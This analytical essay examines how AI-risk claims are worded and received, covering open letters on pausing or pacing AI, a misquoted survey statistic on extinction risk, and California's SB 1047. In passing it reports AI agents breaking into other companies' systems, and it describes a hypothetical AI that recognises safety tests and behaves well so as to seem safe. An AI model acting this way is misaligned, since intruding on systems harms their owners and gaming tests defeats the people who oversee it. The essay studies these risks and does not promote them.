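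Cutting claims from a statement helps it attract more signatures. Suppose 70% of the people an organizer approaches would accept any given claim, and that their opinions on different claims are independent. A statement with one claim would get 70 signatures from every hundred people. If the organizer adds a probability, a date, a route and a remedy, the statement makes five claims, and only about 17 people in a hundred would accept them all.

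The pause letter offers a rough comparison. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that leading researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it, but no leaders of AI companies did except Musk. About ten weeks later, the heads of three leading companies signed a sentence that put more emphasis on extinction but called for no restrictions. They evidently found it easier to acknowledge the danger than to accept a pause. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since explained that the models of early 2023 weren't powerful enough to act coherently in the world, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports. Someone who believed that had a reason to reject the pause and still sign the sentence. Signing the sentence also didn't require anyone to stop training larger models.

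The organizers of an October 2025 statement relied less on vagueness. They called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, signed, and so did Susan Rice, who worked for Barack Obama and Joe Biden. In the organizers' own polling, 64% agreed with the position and 5% supported the status quo. So a blunt demand can attract people who disagree about almost everything else, but this one didn't attract the people whose work it would stop. Vagueness seems to help get signatures from those people in particular.

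Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the 2023 sentence in her State of the Union address that September and proposed an international panel on AI. She had to supply the policy herself, since the signatories hadn't agreed on one. Organizers may count this as a success, because the sentence gave her a reason to act without tying her to a particular plan. But it also let her cite the signatories' authority for a proposal that none of them had signed.

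### Why experts signed the pause letter

Someone who signs a public statement might accept every line of it, or might only be glad that somebody wrote it. In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) tried to find out which was true of the people who signed the pause letter. Both were students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and they emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, along with nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, speaking with 21 signatories and offering an online form to people without time for an interview.

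Struckman and Kupiec did the study for a course, and it was not peer reviewed. About three quarters of the people they wrote to never contributed, and those who did may have been the ones with the most to explain. Struckman and Kupiec call the sample exceptionally small and admit its bias. But the interviewees read and approved how the paper presents them, so it probably doesn't misstate what they were willing to say in public.

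Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed the letter. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed expected one, and he didn't want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs research at an AI institute, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter. Most of the group did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears.

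They signed to draw attention to a broader complaint. Every signatory in the study thought AI development was moving too fast. Some hoped the letter would give companies an excuse to be careful, others wanted regulators to act, and many wanted the public to notice. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, said of his decision, "You weigh it up." The arithmetic above is therefore too strict, because people will sign a text containing claims they reject, provided they like its general direction and expect it to do some good.

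The signatories' reasons therefore matched the letter's thesis much better than the rest of the letter. The thesis, which the institute printed in bold, was that developers should build powerful AI only once they are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable. Most of the interviewees agreed with this, but they were far less committed to the six-month pause, which made the headlines. Most did not expect a pause, and most did not fear extinction, so a reporter could not infer either view from a signature. There were some exceptions, such as James Koppel, who trains software engineers and thought that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build powerful AI.

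The ethicists Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell attacked the letter for ignoring the misuse of AI today in favor of hypothetical future threats. But when Struckman and Kupiec asked signatories what worried them, the signatories named misinformation, voice-cloning scams, lost jobs, people growing attached to chatbots, and a few companies having more power than most countries. The letter itself had also included questions about propaganda and automated jobs. Many signatories agreed with their critics more than either side would have guessed from the coverage, which focused on Musk and Max Tegmark, the institute's president.

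The letter may still have left the public better informed on balance. Before March 2023, few people knew that hundreds of AI researchers thought their own field was moving recklessly. But anyone who took every signature as support for a pause was badly mistaken, and the institute had little reason to correct them.

### "Pacing the Frontier" and its readers

The employees who wrote the July 2026 letter had watched three years of arguments about the word "pause". They warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that the technology could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Because competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow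 down yet.

The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, credits the letter's success to three choices. The writers separated preparing to act from acting, used the word "pace" where earlier campaigns had used "pause" or "shutdown", and left out the full extent of the danger. He thinks they couldn't have been more explicit without losing signatures or important signers. The pause letter's failure with company heads supports this view, but it remains an informed guess because nobody tried another wording on the same employees.

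Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the race to superintelligence, went through the letter clause by clause. His best objection is to the phrase "address emerging risks". He suspects the public will take it to mean fixing models that sometimes break into other companies' computers, as had just happened. He thinks many signatories mean that later systems might replicate, build their own industry and crush humanity. The phrase is accurate, since both are emerging risks, but a reader who thinks only of hacking will underestimate what worries the signatories. Soares thinks the letter's mentions of security measures and oversight encourage this mistake by making the problem sound ordinary.

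Thezvi agrees that the phrase is as ambiguous as possible and says this was deliberate. He also prefers Soares's alternative, in which society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control", but he expects the word "stop" would have lost many signatories. The two hardly disagree about the letter's effect on readers. Thezvi thinks that effect is worth accepting to keep those signatories, while Soares replies that engineers who talked this way about a bridge would look negligent.

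The organizers also published signatories' comments, which show how widely people can disagree while endorsing the same verb. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) copied all 70 on launch day. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that we must coordinate a slowdown to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll could imagine wanting an indefinite ban in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and avoid slowing while competitors advance. Grace Atwood of Anthropic said that slowing down means moving more research into safety, not doing less of it. Lauren Deason of Meta signed but asked for much more clarity about what the ability to pace the frontier means.

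These people all want the option to exist, including Danny Sawyer of Google, who fears that pacing could do more harm than good and signed so that any attempt would at least be planned. The July letter is more honest than the pause letter in that its request is close to what its signatories wanted, whereas many who signed the pause letter didn't expect or even want what it demanded.

The number of signatures also needs careful interpretation. The letter launched with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, and the programmer Simon Willison gives a later count of 1,324. thezvi reprints an estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that the early signatories were 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Most employees had not signed, though many may not have had the chance, and senior people signed at a higher rate. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter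 as companies, and OpenAI placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

Most reporters kept the letter's main condition. Fortune (2026) described tools to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary", and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the text calls for neither a stop nor a pause. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* dropped the softer verb from its headline, but "a way to slow AI" is a fair account of the request. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) treated the letter as part of momentum for "an AI pause or pacing mechanism", as if the two were interchangeable. Even so, the coverage was more accurate than the descriptions of street protests as demands to end AI altogether.

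Some state legislators used the employees' phrase to make a different request. The employees had asked a government to prepare something for later use. Five weeks later, in early September, the lead sponsors of what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety released a letter, posted by the New York State Assembly (2026). They wrote that coordinated initiatives "to pace the frontier" are probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and told the companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately.

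### "Pace" against "pause"

Pausing means stopping for a while, whereas pacing means controlling speed, which may still be high. Someone who thinks the current speed is fine can therefore sign a letter about pacing. The word "pacing" is also less likely to make listeners think of an abandoned technology, which was Rob Miles's worry about the slogan "Pause AI". However, listeners can't tell from it whether anything has to change.

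On September 12, 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", though he added that this does not mean halting training and that progress would still seem fast. His reasons were that AI was helping to build its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan. Each company would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and their governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states.

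The September essay's title uses a phrase from the July letter, which its writer had signed, but the two requests differ in who would act and when. The essay also covers improvements in AI models generally, whereas the letter was about automated AI research. Hadfield signed the letter because he wanted the option to slow down, even though he did not think AI was moving dangerously fast yet. Counting his signature as support for the essay would credit him with a view he had publicly denied.

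The endorsements of the essay were even less specific. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit outside evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but said the details needed work. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Altman's reply was still more useful than Musk's because it included a promise outsiders can check.

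Opponents took the proposal to mean something much closer to "stop". Trump rejected a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* asked whether it was "a safety pause or a strategic retreat". The gentler word may have helped Amodei win over his rivals, but it gained him little support in Washington or Beijing.

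By the end of November, pacing AI development had become harder to distinguish from pausing it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as saying that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". In the same essay, he announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and longer if its safety work was unsatisfactory in January. He also wanted laws to block the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety.

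The signatories of the 2023 pause letter had asked companies to hold off training more powerful systems for six months while leaving most AI research alone. Anthropic was now doing this by itself for about a quarter of that time, while its smaller experiments continued. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) called it "a six-week pause". Unlike the pause the letter proposed, Anthropic's delay doesn't bind its competitors, and Amodei set the terms himself. But it is the same kind of act, and by refusing to call it a pause, he makes his disagreement with the signatories look larger than it now is.

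The remaining disagreement is about whether to stop everyone, and for how long. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. Readers would learn more from a plain answer than from either verb. Amodei's objection that authoritarian states might build AI first would not apply to a universal pause, but his objections that AI has great benefits and that people can build it safely still would. Thezvi suspects that Amodei would refuse even that pause.

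A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. These would cap how capable AI gets, but a company could reach the cap at any speed. The evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Because METR compared whole years, its estimate can't show whether Anthropic slowed down after September, but it does show how fast a company can go while its leader calls for pacing. Thezvi adds that companies have not given the outside evaluators all the promised access.

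### When a bare warning backfires

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in early 2023 that some warnings about AI could do harm. If people hear mainly that AI will soon be very powerful, they may want to build it sooner. If they hear that it's dangerous but not how, or hear only about the risks that are easiest to understand, they get a poor understanding of the danger. When the danger they expect doesn't appear, or engineers fix it, they may decide too quickly that the worst is over and that AI development should move as fast as possible. He preferred messages that explain why the problem is hard, for example that an AI might deceive the people testing it and so could seem safe when it isn't.

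In a hypothetical case, two legislators think there is a 10% chance that a new system is dangerous. The first has heard only that AI could cause extinction, and assumes that a dangerous system would misbehave in nine out of ten safety tests. The second has learned that such a system might recognize a test and behave well, so she expects it to misbehave in only two out of ten. The system then passes a test, which we assume a safe system would always do. By Bayes's rule, the first legislator's estimate falls to 0.1 × 0.1 ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1), or about 1.1%, while the second's falls only to 8.2%. The first legislator is now ready to vote against a safety bill.

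The 2023 sentence on extinction is the most exposed to this problem, because it describes a frightening outcome without explaining how it could happen. The July letter does better because it includes a mechanism, the automation of AI research, though Soares's complaint about "emerging risks" is a version of Karnofsky's worry. A reader who thinks the risk is hacking may relax once the companies improve their security. The superintelligence statement gives some protection because it specifies conditions for ending the ban, and a few months without a disaster would not meet them.

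Karnofsky wasn't against talking to the public. He thought that many people avoid the subject because it feels too weird, and that credible people who discuss it calmly can make it acceptable to take seriously. One reader also distinguished dumbing an idea down from distilling it, which can give the listener a more accurate understanding of a technical argument. The Center for AI Safety now tries to distill the case in *How to discuss AI Risks*, which reduces it to two steps: many experts expect AI far smarter than humans, and there is a good chance that we won't be able to control it. This version is only a few words longer than the 2023 sentence, and it explains how the danger could arise.

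Still, a signed statement can show many people at once that others share their worries, which a good explanation can't do. Without one, a thousand worried employees may each think they are unusual and keep quiet. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the July letter to help establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination. Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in rival companies and countries can all see that the others want to slow down. Klingner read more into the letter than is in its text, but his point about visibility also applies to its weaker request.

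Public statements can also inform outsiders. An anonymous signatory at Anthropic reported that politicians still suspect talk of AI's capabilities is marketing, and a letter in which more than a thousand employees ask for outside control is evidence against that. A reader of thezvi's post who sometimes talks to policymakers called such letters very useful because they give officials cover for a wider range of actions. Another reader doubted that this one would work, comparing its signatories to the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons and had little influence on what governments did with them. The campaign group ControlAI was already collecting British parliamentarians' signatures for a statement on superintelligence in 2025, and such a list can also give politicians cover.

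Both arguments can be right, because Karnofsky was concerned with what listeners believe about the danger and Schulman with what they believe about each other. The organizers of the July letter partly addressed both concerns by publishing signatories' comments. A senator's aide who reads Gao and then Hadfield learns that they disagree about the current pace but both want a way to slow down. But only about 6% of the signatories at launch left a comment, so the aide still has to guess what the others meant.

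## The claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction

A list of signatures shows that some experts are worried, but not how common the worry is among their colleagues. Estimating that requires surveying researchers who haven't volunteered an opinion, which the research group AI Impacts has done four times since 2016. In 2023, campaigners used one figure from its 2022 survey to tell the public that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction.

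### The questions and the answers

For AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), Katja Grace and her colleagues emailed about 4,271 people who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. They received 738 responses (a 17% response rate), some partial. They gave each person a random selection of the questions to cover more topics without lengthening the questionnaire.

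For one question, respondents had to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5%. A quarter of respondents put it at 0%, and 48% put it at 10% or higher. Some very high answers raised the mean to 14%.

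Grace's team wanted to know what respondents meant by "extremely bad", so they asked some of them one of two versions of a more precise question. *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, a Techdirt article by the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, counts the answers in the published data. In the first version, 149 people estimated the probability that "future AI advances" would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median was 5%. In the second, 162 people estimated the probability of the same outcome resulting from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and their median was 10%.

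Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, yet its median was higher. Grace, in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, called the higher figure "weirdly more". Different people answered each version of the question, so no respondent gave inconsistent answers. AI Impacts suggests that the cause was noise, or people's tendency to find a specific story more believable than a general one. The popular claim uses the median from the loss-of-control version.

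### "The A.I. Dilemma" and a corrected sentence

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin co-founded the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology and warned about social media in the 2020 Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*. Harris recalls in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post that in January 2023 they interviewed a hundred leading people in AI and turned what they heard into a talk called "The A.I. Dilemma". The Center describes the first audiences as heads of institutions and major media organizations in New York, Washington and San Francisco.

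In the talk, which The Singju Post also transcribed, Harris said that half of AI researchers believe there is a 10% or greater chance that humans go extinct because they can't control AI. He said it twice, then asked the audience whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing with everyone aboard.

The claim spread quickly after the talk appeared on YouTube that April. Weiss-Blatt found it in Harris's podcast, an NBC interview and a *New York Times* essay by Harris, Raskin and the historian Yuval Harari. AI Impacts' list of articles that cite the survey includes pieces in *The Economist* and Vox and a *Politico* essay calling for a Manhattan Project for AI safety.

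The data would support this version: "In a 2022 survey, 162 conference authors answered a question about how likely it is that human inability to control future advanced AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Half of them guessed at least 10%."

| Words in the talk | Words the data support | Why they had to change |
|---|---|---|
| "AI researchers" | 162 conference authors who answered this question | Five in six of the people invited did not take the survey |
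| "believe" | guessed | The questionnaire requested "current best guesses" |
| "humans go extinct" | extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Respondents could have had either in mind |
| "control AI" | control future advanced AI | The question was not about existing systems |

The corrected claim can keep "half" and "10% or greater." A speaker with less time could say, "Half the researchers who answered one survey question gave at least a 10% chance that we lose control of AI and die out, or end up permanently powerless." That is only six words longer than the sentence on the Center for Humane Technology's website, so saving space hardly justifies the original wording. Even the corrected sentence is filtered evidence if the speaker knows that the general version of the question had a median answer of 5% and leaves that out.

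Upcarta's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* quotes Max Tegmark's version of the claim from *Time*, in which half of AI researchers put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10% or more. This version drops another detail, the words about control. Without them, it describes the general version of the question, on which fewer than half can have given 10% or more. Tegmark could have cited the 48% on the broader question, but that question covered any extremely bad outcome. The NBC presenter Lester Holt was nearly accurate. According to a transcript in *Video Link*, he said that nearly half of the researchers in a survey saw at least a 10% chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction", and Raskin then made the plane comparison.

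Some writers misreported the surveys without trying to alarm people. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, which is sympathetic to worries about AI risk, says that 5% of experts predicted catastrophe in the 2016 survey. This confuses the probability a typical expert gave with the share of experts who were worried, and makes worry look much rarer than it was. Gizmodo reported a later survey as finding that "there's a 5% chance" of AI wiping out humanity, as if the researchers had measured the risk.

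The plane comparison encourages the same mistake. An aircraft engineer who expects a crash has examined the plane and knows how often similar ones fail, whereas the survey's respondents were guessing about machines nobody had designed. The comparison does fairly illustrate that people may refuse to board even if they don't think a disaster is likely.

### What critics said and how Grace replied

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that only 81 people had given 10% or more. Upcarta's article divides 162 by 4,271 to get a response rate of 4%. That figure is itself misleading, because Grace's team randomly chose who would see the control version, and most of the 738 respondents did not see it. A random sample of 162 is enough to estimate, to within about 8 percentage points, what share of all respondents would have given 10% or more.

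The people who never took the survey are a bigger problem. The true share among the invited authors is about 9% if none of them would have given 10% or more, and about 91% if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly altered form of the general question to people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard on the subject. Their mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023.

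In 2022, a reader asked whether a logo on the survey had attracted people worried about AI. The answer in *2022 ai expert survey results* was that there was probably no data on selection bias. Grace has since published some in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, mostly from the 2023 survey. The invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, most respondents could earn about $50, and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. People who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median estimate as everyone else, 5%. Researchers who had studied in Asia replied less often and gave higher estimates, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the overall estimate.

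This is good evidence that committed activists did not produce the result. It is weaker evidence about people who delete such emails or dislike such surveys. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he read the 2023 questions and declined because many of them were asked from the perspective of an "AI-doomer". Grace doubts that many people refuse for such reasons, but she has little evidence. In 2024 she offered non-respondents a link to explain why they had not taken part. Only twelve did, and two of them objected to the likely consequences of such research.

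Dietterich's complaint was also about wording. Some questions told respondents to assume that machines will outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part because the questions never specified how extinction would happen. The most worrying evidence comes from a 2023 experiment in which Karger and colleagues gave people examples of rare events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". This lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of nearly a million.

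Grace replies that she asks about extinction in several ways for this reason, and that the medians stay between 5% and 10%. She knows of no other study that has reproduced Karger's result, and she argues that someone who meant 0.0001% would have entered 0% or 1% in her survey, not 5%. That seems right for most respondents. But all of her versions ask for a percentage, so we can't infer from their agreement how people would answer in a different format.

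The researcher who ran the survey concedes more to her critics about the word "extinction". Some respondents wrote about other disasters in their comments, and she thinks they may have placed only a small share of the probability on literal extinction. She says that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can therefore mislead.

Critics also doubt that anyone can forecast extinction risk. Dietterich doesn't think most respondents carried out a careful risk analysis, and nobody asked them to justify their numbers. Grace largely agrees and calls the answers rough estimates, but she gives two reasons to collect them anyway. First, people used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the answers show that this is false even if the forecasts are poor. Second, governments have to act on somebody's guess about the future, and she would rather they used guesses from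 people who know the technology. Her first reason is stronger, but it supports only the claim that many researchers are worried. It doesn't support the plane comparison, which assumes that the 10% is roughly accurate.

### Larger surveys and a higher median

In October 2023 Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six venues, instead of two, and 2,778 of them, or 15%, took part. The team kept both versions of the extinction question and added a third, which limited the general one to the next hundred years. The median answer was 10% for the control version and 5% for the other two. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the wording, and only the control version reached half. Anyone who repeated Harris's sentence that winter had a much larger survey to support it, but was still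 relying on the wording that produced the highest number.

The next survey did not have that problem. The team collected answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the team sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses and analyzed 1,580 of them. The median for the general version had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

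The popular claim is therefore less of an exaggeration now than when Harris made it, because a speaker no longer has to choose the control version to get to half. The other corrections still apply. The question still covers disempowerment as well as extinction, and only 10% of the people invited responded, compared with 17% in 2022. Portfolio adds that the survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less at these venues.

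The figure also doesn't show what researchers want done. In the same survey, 34% were most optimistic about a future in which AI develops faster than it does now, and another 34% preferred slower development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favored slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Differences in the respondents or the questions could explain the gap between the surveys as much as a change of mind could.

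### What listeners get from expert authority

Most people can't check an argument about machines that don't exist, so they look at what experts think. This is sensible when the experts agree and have often been right before, but on extinction they disagree and have no track record. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of respondents to the December 2024 survey gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. He concludes that outsiders have no consensus to defer to.

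Expert authority can still give a legislator who has dismissed extinction risk as science fiction a reason to spend an hour on it. The survey provides that reason even if every author who ignored the 2022 invitation thought the risk was below 10%, because roughly 370 published researchers would still have put it at 10% or higher. The idea may be wrong, but when so many specialists take it seriously, raising it isn't a sign that someone is a crank.

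The legislator doesn't get any reason to think the idea is true, so a rival statistic can easily change his mind. Suppose an opponent tells him about another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named extinction or a similar catastrophe as their main worry. An article about it, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers the question in its title with "Our survey suggests not". That answer is as misleading as Harris's sentence, because a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. A legislator who has only heard the numbers will think one of the surveys must be wrong.

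Repetition can also make a number look better supported than it is. By September 2026, 10% had become a familiar estimate among individual experts. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that such a figure didn't seem unreasonable, but added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it," as quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models AI Impacts' general question. Companies train these models on text that repeats the experts' figures, so the models' agreement probably comes from that text and adds no independent support.

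Harris and Raskin could have found a better statistic in the 2022 survey. Grace's team had also shown respondents a short argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that capable systems with slightly wrong goals may ruin things their makers forgot to specify. Of those who answered, 82% thought he had identified at least a moderately important problem, and only 4% said it wasn't a real one. Respondents disagreed here too, with 40% saying it was less valuable to work on than other problems in AI. But quoting the 82% requires explaining Russell's argument, so the audience would have heard a reason for concern along with the experts' opinion of it.

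## California's SB 1047 and the choice not to argue from extinction

A legislator who takes the experts' worry seriously has to write a law that courts can apply and that names the harm it covers. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill on the most powerful AI models. Nathan Calvin, whom The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod* interviewed about the bill, was senior policy counsel at one of its co-sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The fund is the political arm of the nonprofit that published the one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023, but the bill does not contain the word "extinction".

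### What the bill required

SB 1047 covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million, along with expensive modifications of such models. Its central term was "critical harm", which had four parts:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
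- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

Under SB 1047, a developer would have to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and build in a way to shut it down completely before training a covered model. The developer would then have to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026. Developers would have 72 hours to report safety incidents, employees who raised concerns would have legal protection, and the state's attorney general could sue. The bill also included plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an account by supporters, traces that idea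 to Economic Security Project Action, a progressive group that wanted the benefits of AI shared broadly.

In August, Wiener weakened the bill, partly along lines Anthropic had proposed. He dropped the plan for a new regulatory division and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had happened. The legislature passed the bill easily, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

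The blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi) reprinted Governor Newsom's veto message in full in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* (2024). Newsom objected that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security about controlling this fast-moving technology" when smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also said the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or handled sensitive data, and he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

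The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Sad times for AI safety*, called Newsom's first reason for vetoing the bill disingenuous and said nobody on either side took it seriously. A commenter named Malcolm replied that the demand for "empirical evidence and science" was a better reason, and that Newsom's critics had skipped it.

Even if Newsom had other motives, the bill's wording made the objection in his veto message easy to raise. The largest models are the most likely to be able to escape human control, so someone who fears that outcome has an obvious reason to regulate them first. But a size threshold will seem arbitrary to someone who thinks of AI as software that mishandles loans or medical records. The bill used the threshold without giving the argument for it, so Newsom could judge it by how well it addressed a different concern.

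### What supporters left out and opponents supplied

The bill came closest to describing a loss of control in its third kind of critical harm and in a rule that classed a model's autonomous actions as safety incidents if no user had requested them. Its opening findings warned about AI "not properly subject to human controls", but the examples that followed were weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. A reader could take the phrase to mean that people might misuse AI, a much more familiar problem than an AI that resists its makers.

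Supporters mostly argued in the same terms. More than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies wrote to Newsom that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as "expanded access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure". After the veto, Wiener called it a setback for everyone who believes in "oversight of massive corporations". These may have been his real concerns. A bill has many authors, and one may worry mainly about a risk that another cites in place of extinction. Nate Soares, who thinks the bill should have been about extinction, says it was commendable that Wiener also tried to deal with lesser threats.

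Opponents attacked the extinction argument even though the bill's supporters had left it out. The AI researcher Andrew Ng told the *Financial Times* that the bill created "massive liabilities for science-fiction risks". Others questioned the sponsors' motives. The news site Pirate Wires reported that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had co-founded a company that sold AI safety tools and might profit from the bill. Hendrycks then gave up his stake. Such suspicions were common enough that *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* jokes about them, saying that Economic Security Project Action "isn't part of our conspiracy". Supporters therefore drew much of the criticism they would have faced for arguing from extinction.

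Some opposition had nothing to do with extinction, so candor about it would not have removed that opposition. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, argued in *SB 1047 is Amended* that software had flourished because developers could release it without permission and with broad waivers of liability. He called the bill "a light attack on foundational elements of the digital economy" and thought so large a change needed strong justification. If a sponsor had told him plainly about extinction, he could have accepted or rejected that justification, but he would still have had his objection about open-source developers.

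Vague wording also caused trouble. In the discussion of *Guide to SB 1047*, one reader feared that courts could read "other grave harms to public safety and security" broadly enough to give California a veto over every advanced model in the country. Under *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, a reader of an early draft of the bill asked whether "hazardous capability" meant helping someone hotwire a car, build a bomb or develop a weapon to wipe out humanity. The reader later found the draft's definition, which limited the term to listed harms that would be significantly harder to cause without the model. People who had not seen the definition supplied their own meaning.

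### Polls that described two different bills

Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047* described the fight over the bill as most of the public, "according to polls", and hundreds of top scientists against companies with money at stake, though opponents also had a poll.

| Who paid for the poll | What respondents read about SB 1047 | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favors regulation | AI companies would have to run safety tests, and would be liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken "appropriate precautions" | 70% | 13% |
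| California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill | A new state agency would determine how companies can develop AI; small startups might pay tens of millions in fines; jobs and investment might leave the state | 28% | 46% |

Both polls took place in California in the summer of 2024. Supporters led by 57 points in one and trailed by 18 in the other, a 75-point gap too large for a change in public opinion to explain. Most respondents had probably never thought about the bill, so each poll mainly measured reactions to a paragraph that the poll's sponsor had written.

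The Chamber's paragraph was more misleading than the institute's. Most people who read "small startup" don't picture a company that spends more than $100 million training a single model, so the Chamber's wording probably left respondents with a false belief about whom the bill covered. The institute's wording was closer to the bill's text but mentioned only the appealing parts. Few people oppose safety tests or appropriate precautions until they hear the drawbacks. A third poll, for the Center for AI Safety, found 77% in favor of requiring companies to test models for safety risks, but hardly anyone had disputed that testing was popular.

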